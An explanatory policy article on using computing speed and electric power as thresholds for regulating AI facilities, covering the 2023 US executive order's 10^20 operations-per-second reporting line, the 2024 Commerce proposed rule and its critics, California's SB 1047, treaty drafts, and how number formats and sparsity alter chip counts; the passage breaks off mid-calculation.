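# Computing Capacity and Electric Power as Thresholds in AI Rules and Treaty Proposals

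## What a rule about AI facilities measures

Most rules on artificial intelligence apply to a company, a product or an AI model. A smaller group applies to the facility where the computing happens. Once a facility passes a set size, its owner must report it, needs a licence for it, or may not run it. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have defined that size in operations per second, numbers of chips and megawatts of electric power. The best-known threshold is the 10^20 operations per second in the US executive order on AI of October 2023, above which companies had to report a computing cluster to the government. The European Union sets a much lower threshold for a different purpose. Under a European Commission regulation, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must send figures to a European database, which the EU will use to rate the sites' sustainability.

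### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training it means adjusting those numbers through an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. AI chips are processors built to do that arithmetic efficiently. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It is faster on shorter numbers, which makes rules based on speed harder to write. No sharp border separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses the combined speed of the machines instead of relying on that distinction.

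Training a leading model on one chip would take far too long, so companies connect thousands of them. A computing cluster is a set of machines with AI chips, networked to work on one task. A data center is the building or campus that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. People use the two terms loosely, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them because an inspector could know of every data center in a country and still miss an undeclared cluster inside one of them. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the largest sites, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 kilometers apart, whether or not they are networked together.

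### Speed and total

Operations per second is a rate, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a particular model. Both are often abbreviated as some spelling of "FLOP", so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s and rounds each one up to 10^15 operations per second. The cluster then runs at 10^18 operations per second. In a day, which has 86,400 seconds, it gets through about 8.6 × 10^22 operations, and in just under 12 days it reaches 10^24, the total above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. With 10,000 chips the same total takes 28 hours. With 16 chips it takes two years. (All this assumes that the chips never idle. At half of full speed, which is what Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training, every one of these times doubles.)

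A limit on computing speed can stand in for a limit on total operations if nobody is willing to run slower hardware for longer. Scher and colleagues rely on this in their draft, which forbids anyone to keep a cluster faster than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. They reason that an illegally large training run on unmonitored chips would then be infeasibly slow. This works for the prohibition at 10^24 operations. It works less well for the draft's lower threshold of 10^22, where approval and monitoring become mandatory, because 16 H100s at full speed pass it in about a week.

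A facility threshold is always a rule about what an owner could do, since the owner of a fast cluster may use it for years to answer chatbot queries and never train a large model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) treat hardware speed and training compute as separate quantities. Regulators can use training compute to pick out models for special treatment, and hardware speed to help govern the machines. The two are linked because someone who knows a cluster's specifications can work out whether it could train a model of a given size.

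### What "100 megawatts" can refer to

A site's electric power is a rough guide to its computing capacity, because chips use electricity to compute. But a site has several power figures. IT power is what the computing equipment alone draws. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Contracted grid capacity is what a utility has agreed to supply, and it can be higher or lower than either of the other two.

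Epoch AI used Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems to estimate how a data center uses power at peak operation. Of 100 megawatts of facility power, about 71 go to IT equipment, including about 63 to the servers and only 41 to the AI chips themselves. The ratio of facility power to IT power, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), varies with the owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. A limit of 100 megawatts of facility power would then let Google install 83 megawatts of computing equipment and a less efficient rival 71. A limit on IT power would treat them alike. The EU regulation uses IT power, which the law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarizes as the total power demand of the network, server and storage equipment installed in the computer room. A rule that relies on PUE must also specify whether it means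 the peak or the average, because the industry usually reports a yearly average and cooling takes more power on hot days.

Data centers often draw less power than their grid contracts allow. Ireland has 2 gigawatts of contracted data centers, but not all of them are connected and using their full allowance yet. Once they are, they will make up nearly a third of the country's demand, according to the *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) from EirGrid, the national grid operator.

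Grid capacity can also understate a site's power use, as it did in Memphis. The AI company xAI powered the first chips of its Colossus 1 site with temporary gas turbines while it waited for a grid connection. According to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the site was taking 150 megawatts from the grid by May 2025 and had another 150 megawatts of batteries for outages and peak hours. Based on satellite images, the energy-data firm Cleanview believes a second substation has since raised the grid supply to 300 megawatts. A regulator who counted only grid power would have undercounted Colossus in its first months, and might undercount future sites by much more. In Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), a survey of announced projects by a data-center research body, the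 largest proposals are campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build their own power plants off the grid. If they do, some of the world's biggest AI sites will have no contracted grid capacity.

A rule also has to specify whether it means a site's current operating capacity or its planned capacity. In November 2026 the largest site that Epoch AI tracked, the Amazon campus at New Carlisle that Anthropic uses, had an operating capacity of about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Planned capacity is substantially larger at several of the sites on the list.

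### Why attach a rule to a facility

The main attraction of a rule about facilities is that it can apply early. A facility exists before anyone trains a model in it, and its construction is visible before that. Epoch AI's list of planned sites reaches two to three years ahead. A rule about training compute has nothing to apply to until somebody plans a training run. Scher and colleagues consider this difference in timing close to decisive. They argue that once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which takes far more intrusive measures.

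Hardware is also hard to copy. Sastry and colleagues contrast it with data and algorithms, which anyone can duplicate at almost no cost once they are published. While one person's work occupies a chip, no one else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it.

Large AI sites are also costly to build, and their size makes them hard to overlook. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and the rest to buildings, land and utility works. The cooling units usually stand outside or on the roof, with rows of backup generators along the walls and a substation close by. In the United States, the generators normally require an air-quality permit, which is often public. An inspector can also walk in and count the equipment, which nobody can do with an algorithm.

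A facility's computing capacity and electric power don't show what its machines are doing. Sastry and colleagues concede that most data centers also host work unrelated to AI, and that telling the two apart would require owners to monitor and report how customers use their computers, which would reduce privacy somewhat. They also concede that a small, specialized model could be dangerous and need little computing. A facility threshold, wherever it is set, does little to address the risk from such models. The case for facility rules depends on the view that the gravest risks come from the largest training runs, or at least come from them first.

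### Reporting, licensing and caps

The legal consequence of crossing a threshold matters as much as its numerical value. A reporting threshold requires the owner to declare the facility, and the authorities may record its location, owner and size in an official registry. A licensing threshold requires the owner to get permission, usually with conditions. A cap prohibits any facility larger than the limit.

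*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates the thresholds in treaty proposals that trigger prohibitions from those that trigger licensing or monitoring duties. One of the proposals it compares, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would require a licence from 10^18 operations per second and set a cap at 10^20. The cap happens to match the threshold above which the US order required a report to the government.

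A reporting threshold set too low makes some owners fill in forms unnecessarily, whereas a cap set too low stops legitimate projects and gives their owners a strong incentive to dispute the definitions, such as whether cooling or a building across the road counts. Lawmakers can therefore allow a wider margin for error with a reporting duty than with a cap. A licence also requires an authority with enough staff and expertise to grant or refuse it. These categories can overlap. Scher and colleagues would let clusters above 16 H100s keep operating only where inspectors can monitor them, so the same number serves as a cap outside monitored facilities and as an entry condition for them.

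### Three tests for a measure

For lawmakers worried about the training of powerful models, operations per second is a fairly close measure and megawatts a looser one, because plenty of other things use electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated 10,275 megawatts between them. A large mine can draw as much power as an AI data center, and just as steadily. Baker and colleagues give these other uses as a reason to base verification on AI computing rather than electricity.

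Outsiders can check a facility's power more easily than its computing speed. Utilities meter power, and analysts can estimate it from outside. When Epoch AI lacks better information about a site, it counts the cooling units in satellite images and calculates the IT power from those. It expects the result to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. To get from power to operations per second, it has to infer which chips are inside from estimates of what the company bought a quarter earlier, which adds a second error. An outsider who wants a firm figure for computing speed needs to see the owner's records or inspect the racks.

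So far, a given computing speed has not meant the same thing a few years later. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a threshold set at today's record would be about one thirty-fifth of the record in three years.

### How a threshold goes stale

A fixed computing threshold can come to cover facilities that nobody meant to regulate. As chips improve and ordinary companies and universities buy them, speeds that only a few giant clusters once reached become common. Baker and colleagues warn that today's industrial-grade computing may one day be consumer-grade. A registry would then fill up with sites that don't interest the people who keep it, and a cap would be worse because it would restrict those sites.

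A fixed threshold can also miss facilities it was meant to catch, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year, and they conclude that the size of cluster worth monitoring falls at the same rate. If a worrying model took 10,000 chips to train, an equally capable one would take a 27th as many three years later, or about 370, and a threshold fixed at 10,000 would miss it. Power limits weaken further as chips become more efficient, because the same megawatts then support more computing.

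A threshold can be too low for one purpose and too high for another at the same time, so how it should change depends on what it is for. A threshold meant to monitor whoever is at the frontier has to rise as clusters grow. Baker and colleagues lean this way because they doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. They define "large-scale" computing as thousands of high-end chips and deliberately avoid tying it to today's models, which keeps the definition current but requires someone to decide every year what counts as high-end. A threshold meant to keep a dangerous capability from existing anywhere has to fall, and it becomes harder to enforce as it does. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can still find most facilities equal to 10,000 H100s if the owners don't try to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

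## The US reporting line of 10^20 operations per second

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 contains a short requirement to report large computing clusters, alongside a longer list of duties for companies that develop AI models. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies within 90 days, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. The section doesn't bind companies directly, so what cluster owners had to do depended on how the Commerce Department carried out the instruction.

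### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a)(i) covered companies that developed, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This was the order's term for a large, general-purpose AI model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior.

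Section 4.2(a)(ii) covers hardware and applies more broadly, to companies, individuals and any other organization that acquires, develops or possesses a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The owner doesn't have to be an AI developer, so a university or a cloud company that only rents out its machines would count. The order names only three facts that a report must include: the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. It doesn't mention the types of chips, the customers or the electricity supply.

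Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, including "model weight" and "watermarking", but not "computing cluster". That left the definition to section 4.2(b), which requires the Secretary of Commerce to set and regularly update technical conditions for models and clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The section gives no deadline, and interim conditions applied until the Secretary acted. A developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. An owner had to report a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI if its machines were in a single data center and shared a fast network.

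"Theoretical maximum" means the speed on the chips' specification sheets, multiplied by the number of chips. An owner can't get under the line by running the machines slowly or leaving some of them idle. (Read literally, the clause covers only a cluster of exactly 10^20, since the drafters left out "at least". Sastry and colleagues sensibly read it as more than 10^20.)

### How the cluster line fits the model line

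A cluster that runs at 10^20 operations per second performs 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run takes 29 days. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold for clusters can therefore train a model at its reporting threshold for models in about a month.

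| Cluster speed (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 operations at full speed | Time at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10^19 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 36 days | 90 days |
| 10^20 | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| 10^21 | 28 hours | 2.9 days |

A month is a short time for a training run, though. A company willing to take 90 days needs less than a third of the threshold speed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, says that the threshold is too high to cover every cluster able to train a leading model, but that the reports should still help identify which companies matter.

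The gap wasn't serious for American developers, because the reporting line for models applied separately. A developer who trained a 10^26-operation model on a slower cluster still had to report the model, so the government would learn of the training run from the developer instead of the cluster's owner.

The gap was bigger for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to propose rules under which cloud companies would report a foreign customer who trained a large model on their machines. The interim test applied only if the training used more than 10^26 operations and the cluster met the 10^20 definition. A foreign customer who rented a cluster half that fast could pass 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40 percent utilization, and the cloud company would not have had to report it under that test.

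The cluster threshold is far too high to match the lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second completes 10^23 operations in 17 minutes. A developer could complete them in a month with about 100 H100s, a thousandth of the reportable speed, running at 40 percent of full speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), researchers had estimated by July 2024 that one existing model met the biological threshold, while nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. Because the order set no lower cluster threshold for biological models, it could not have alerted the government to hardware for the next one.

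### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls and surveys of defense-related industries, proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). Anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second would notify the bureau by email on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The notice would also include the owner's plans for the next six months. The owner would have 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a confusing one. An owner with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before the reporting duty ended.

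The duty to report a cluster depended on who owned it, regardless of its location. The bureau's definition of a "covered U.S. person" included organizations set up under American law and their foreign branches, so an American company would have had to report a cluster it owned abroad.

Because reports would include plans for the next six months, officials would usually hear of a cluster before its owner switched it on. If reports covered only past activity, a company with a cluster at the reporting line could finish three training runs of a month each before the government received a report on any of them.

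The bureau's proposed rule also follows the industry convention of counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, even when a chip performs them as one combined step. Most of the arithmetic in AI training consists of such steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The order defines an integer or floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers, but it doesn't specify how to count combined steps, so an owner who preferred a smaller number might have counted each as one.

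The other addition is the phrase "without sparsity". Some AI chips can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros in a model fall in a regular pattern, and manufacturers advertise twice the speed for such work. Developers rarely train large models that way. If owners reported the advertised speed, a cluster half the size would cross the line. Without the rules on sparsity and on counting operations, two owners of identical machines could honestly report speeds that differ by a factor of four. One could count a multiplication and addition as one operation and ignore sparsity, while the other counted them as two and used the advertised speed. The bureau didn't specify a number format, which can change the reported speed by just as much.

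The bureau kept both headline figures. It changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement of a single data center.

Part of the rule covered computing clusters, but the bureau's follow-up questions did not have to address them. The four required topics were activities related to developing models, possession of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), red-team results, and other matters of model safety or national security. The bureau could add questions on other topics, but a cloud company that owned a large cluster and trained nothing would still have received questions meant for model developers after emailing its notice. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit worried about AI that surpasses human intelligence, noticed this and recommended a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, usage and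 security of clusters. It wanted owners to list their chips by type and number, describe the connections between them, and report each cluster's total power use and any long-term electricity contracts. The government could then have used the power and contract information to check a claimed computing speed against a utility's records.

### The case for the rule and the objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on grounds of defense supply, arguing in the Federal Register that makers of military equipment, intelligence systems and cybersecurity software would come to depend on the most capable AI models. The bureau said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, in case it had to stimulate development. The government also wanted to know whether the models were reliable and secure,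 and what an adversary might do with them. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presenting the rule as a way to keep pace with the technology.

Trade associations mostly accepted the purpose and complained about the workload. The bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together, and expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the thresholds. Divided among 15, that is 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, called this a vast underestimate, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, agreed. Both wanted reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) explained where the hours would go: staff who run the computing infrastructure,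 staff who test models, business teams that forecast customers' demand, and lawyers for all of them. (The Chamber treated 333 hours as the bureau's maximum per company. It is really the minimum, since fewer companies would have to share the same 5,000 hours.)

Most of this work comes from the questions about models. Reporting that a cluster exists, where it is and how fast it runs shouldn't take an owner 333 hours, and none of the three associations argued that it would. Their question about clusters was whether a company had to report the same one every quarter. In explaining the rule, the bureau promised that a company with no changes could send a short notice saying so, but the draft regulation provided a short form only for companies with no reportable activities. The question was therefore fair, and a final rule could have settled it in one sentence.

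Commenters also made a good point about security. The rule would have had companies email their notices, and a complete set would list the country's most valuable AI sites. SIIA warned that anyone who got into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the separate message with its password.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology-policy think tank, called computing power a poor guide to risk, because a model trained with enormous computing resources may be harmless while a better-designed one trained with less is dangerous. It recommended thresholds based on how well models perform, and noted that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, already favored assessing capabilities. MIRI agreed that training compute is an imperfect measure but called it the best one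 available. It estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

The center's objection is stronger against the reporting line for models than against the one for clusters. A regulator can test a model's performance, but a cluster has no comparable performance to test and may not have trained anything yet. The center's alternative can replace the threshold of 10^26 operations for models, but for facilities its only alternative to the threshold of 10^20 operations per second is to end the reporting requirement. The center itself wrote that collecting data on the AI industry would help the government understand the country's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and cluster reports would mainly serve that purpose.

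Other opponents thought that Commerce should not use this law to collect the information. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that campaigns for limited government, called the rule an abuse of Korean War-era powers. The foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) recounts how Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already challenged Raimondo on the point at a budget hearing in June. It reports that she answered with other examples of the law's use, such as semiconductors. Some supporters of the rule were also uneasy about its legal basis. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, backed the reporting requirements and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly, which would have protected them from a change of president.

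The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the bureau to go much further. In the institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a registry of every collection of advanced chips in the United States that met the order's 10^20 definition, with each chip listed individually. Chipmakers would report large purchases, data centers would report the type and number of their chips, and the bureau could compare the two. Later, mechanisms built into the chips would confirm where they were. The registry addressed a weakness in the proposed rule, which gave officials no second source for checking what owners reported. A violation of the rule could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. The fine would have done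 little to deter a large company, so the prison term would have been the main deterrent.

The order required regular updates to the thresholds but did not specify whether the updates should follow the industry's leaders or a fixed level of danger. MIRI foresaw a need to lower the model threshold as training became more efficient, while the bureau predicted that updates might limit how many more companies the rule covered as AI spread, which implies raising the thresholds.

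### What companies reported in 2024

The government has publicly described only one data collection, a mandatory survey of companies that the bureau issued on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share safety test results and report large computing clusters.

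It is less clear whether owners of clusters did so. The bureau wrote in the Federal Register that it had sent the survey to companies it identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. That would leave out a cloud company that owned a large cluster but had no such model. But Thea Rozman-Kendler told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that the department was still working on a survey of "frontier" AI developers and computing cluster providers (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). She was the assistant secretary responsible for the survey, so her description is some evidence that it covered cluster owners, but later in the same testimony she described it as a survey of AI developers alone. In September the bureau was calling it a pilot.

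The survey's questions seem to have been mostly about models. In its comments on how to improve the survey, SIIA discussed questions about performance benchmarks, companies' willingness to pause development, and the role of outside evaluators, but did not complain about a question on clusters.

The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, and the government never published a count of reported clusters. The closest figure is the bureau's estimate, made eight months after the survey went out, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This wide range suggests that the bureau still had a poor idea of who owned what, even though it had the power to demand answers. The range may also reflect how high the line was. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100 chips to reach it, based on the chip's 16-bit speed.

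The quarterly reporting system never operated, and Commerce sent only a single survey to a handful of large companies, whose answers remain secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through hardware, nevertheless concludes that the order showed compute-based reporting to be administratively workable. The review rightly adds that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against companies trying to evade them, but even with that caveat, the evidence for its conclusion is weak. The survey shows that Commerce could write to a few companies it already knew about, and it would have been harder to find a cluster whose owner it didn't know about.

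### After the revocation

President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, signed three days later. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated to cover these events), agencies were also told to review their actions under the old order and rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

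The bureau had not finalized its rule. AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as proposed and not enacted. Companies were therefore never required to report clusters quarterly, and the instruction to create that requirement ended with the order.

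The bureau's authority to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 executive order delegated that authority to Commerce, so it didn't depend on Executive Order 14110. A later Secretary could in principle send cluster owners a new survey with a 10^20 threshold, or any other, without a new executive order on AI. But the relevant parts of the act are temporary, and Rozman-Kendler warned Congress that they would expire on September 30, 2025 unless it renewed them.

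### California's version

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, nearly made the cluster definition state law. It defined a computing cluster in almost the same words as the order, as machines that are on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and can train AI. The bill added the words "at least", which the order lacks, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center.

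The California bill used the same number for a different duty. Operators of clusters that met it would have had to investigate a customer whenever that customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, for which the main threshold was again 10^26 operations. They would have had to establish who the customer was and whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records of access, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. They would not have had to report their clusters to the state. The federal reporting rule was meant to give the government information about industry, while the California bill would have made the owner of the hardware partly responsible for what customers did with it.

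Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticized its focus on the largest and most expensive models because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous and it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold for models but puts no duties on operators of private clusters.

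### What US policy uses in 2026

Federal policy has since moved toward the kind of threshold that the Center for Data Innovation recommended. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, selects AI models by what they can do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. The results determine whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Developers of advanced models may then choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new system before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

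Capability tests avoid the main weakness of computing thresholds because they can flag a small model with dangerous skills and clear a large harmless one. But agencies can't run a benchmark until a model exists, so the tests give no warning while a company is still building the facility. The benchmarks are also classified, so outsiders can't work out which models they cover, whereas any owner with a specification sheet could calculate whether a cluster passed 10^20 operations per second. More fundamentally, the Congressional Research Service points out that participation is voluntary and major developers might decline.

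National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a related document issued three days after the order, does address facilities. It directs defense and intelligence officials to work with industry to protect data centers from outsiders. The help includes shared information, joint testing and technical support.

Proposals in Congress would go beyond voluntary review. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All of these powers apply to models and their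 developers.

The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to reopening the question of whether to regulate computing facilities. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, including bounds on "inputs to the development" of frontier models. Computing capacity is an obvious input and the easiest to count. A regulator with this power would first have to decide how to count operations, but could then set a maximum speed for a training cluster. Using a number like 10^20 as a maximum would be far more restrictive than using it as a reporting threshold, as the 2023 rule did.

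## Counting operations: number formats, chip generations and H100-equivalents

The count of about 101,000 H100s for 10^20 operations per second assumes 16-bit numbers. Each H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 are enough. Because neither the 2023 order nor the 2024 proposal named a format, a company with 60,000 H100s could have counted itself above or below the threshold without misreporting anything. The choice of format changes the result much more with newer chips.

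### Speeds in three formats

A number format sets how many bits, or binary digits, a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Shorter formats are less precise, but they take up less memory and let a chip process more numbers at once. AI models still work well at the lower precision. In 4-bit work, chips also attach a shared scaling factor to each small group of numbers, which adjusts the 16 available values to the group's range. NVIDIA says that its own 4-bit format often loses less than 1 percent in accuracy compared with 8-bit.

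The table lists the speed of four NVIDIA chips in quadrillions (10^15) of operations per second, with the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second in brackets. The figures come from NVIDIA's published specifications for the H100 and for the eight-chip servers that hold the other three. Blackwell is the generation after the H100's, and Rubin is the newest.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
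|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.989 (101,000) | 1.98 (50,500) | none |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 (44,400) | 4.5 (22,200) | 9 (11,100) |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.25 (44,400) | 4.5 (22,200) | 13.5 (7,400) |
| Rubin | 4 (25,000) | 17.5 (5,700) | 35 (2,900) |

The number of chips falls by a factor of 35 from the first cell of the table to the last. NVIDIA sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so an owner reaches 10^20 with 40 racks if counting 4-bit operations but needs almost 350 if counting 16-bit operations.

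Most of the recent improvement in NVIDIA's chips has been in the short number formats. From the B200 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose by less than 80 percent while 4-bit speed nearly quadrupled. The company projects that Rubin will train some large models with a quarter as many chips as the B200. It credits the 4-bit speed first, along with more memory and faster links. If that projection is even roughly right, a rule that counts only 16-bit operations will increasingly understate what a cluster can train.

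Even among 8-bit operations, the count depends on whether the numbers are integers or floating-point. Integers are evenly spaced, whereas floating-point numbers are closer together near zero, which suits AI models better. The H100 and the B200 handle both kinds at the same speed, but Rubin performs 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second and only 0.25 quadrillion 8-bit integer operations. The executive order's definition of an operation covers both. An owner would need 5,700 Rubins to reach the threshold if floating-point operations were counted, but 400,000 if integer operations were counted.

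### Reading a data sheet

All the speeds in the table are dense, meaning they exclude the gain from skipping zeros, known as sparsity. The sparse speeds advertised for recent NVIDIA chips assume that two of every four neighboring numbers in a model are zero.

The H100's specifications list 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. University of Tübingen's *H100*, a page for users of the university's cluster, explains that the starred values assume sparsity and that the dense values are half as large. The chip's dense 8-bit speed is also 1,979 trillion operations per second, so a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it refers to sparse 16-bit or dense 8-bit operations.

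Halving a chip's advertised sparse speed no longer always gives its dense speed. Rubin's top speed is 50 quadrillion operations per second in sparse 4-bit, but its dense 4-bit speed is 35 quadrillion. The B300's sparse 4-bit speed is only a third higher than its dense one. A rule can avoid the problem by requiring the dense figure, as the bureau proposed in 2024, but owners then have to find that figure.

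Comparisons between chip generations can mix formats too. NVIDIA has described Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares 15 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit with 2 quadrillion in 8-bit. With both chips in 8-bit, the ratio is about 2.3. The 15 quadrillion is higher than the 13.5 quadrillion in the table because NVIDIA rates the same chip differently depending on the system around it. For example, NVIDIA rates a Blackwell chip in its GB200 rack at 2.5 quadrillion in 16-bit instead of 2.25, so 40,000 chips reach the threshold instead of 44,400. NVIDIA also marks its Rubin figures as preliminary. A "theoretical maximum" on a data sheet is therefore less definite than it sounds, although differences of 10 percent matter far less than the choice of format.

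### What "for training AI" narrows

The order's threshold applied to a cluster's theoretical maximum speed "for training AI", which excludes some of the speeds listed for a chip. Scientists who simulate weather or nuclear explosions use 64-bit numbers. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a cluster would need 1.5 million H100s to reach the threshold at that speed. But developers don't train large models in 64-bit, so an owner couldn't reasonably have used that figure. The wording also excludes Rubin's 50 quadrillion operations per second, which NVIDIA lists for inference, meaning running a model that has already been trained.

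The wording doesn't specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations. Read literally, the theoretical maximum for training is the speed in the fastest format that can be used for training. On an H100 that is 8-bit, which NVIDIA has promoted as a way to train models faster. The count of 101,000 chips assumes that the drafters had 16-bit in mind. Developers' practice doesn't give a single answer, because training runs often mix formats, with most multiplications in a shorter one and the steps that need more precision in a longer one.

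The meaning of the words also changes as training methods improve. NVIDIA marketed Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit format for inference, but its June 2026 data sheet for Rubin lists 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second under training. A cluster can therefore cross the reporting threshold without new hardware. Thirty thousand B200s perform 6.75 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit and 1.35 × 10^20 in 8-bit, so their owner would have to report them once 8-bit training was accepted as normal. That might be sensible, since the cluster has become more useful for training, but the owner and the regulator would have to agree on when 8-bit training became normal.

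### Multiplying speed by bit length

US export officials have already had to replace one measure of computing speed because computer design changed. For years they rated computers by composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 2006 they switched to a new formula, adjusted peak performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave credit for operations on short numbers and could not properly distinguish the specialized supercomputers that worried the government from machines built with cheap, widely sold processors. Raising the old limit would not have helped, because the formula ranked the machines wrongly.

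For AI chips the bureau uses total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 in 16-bit:

989 × 16 = 15,824

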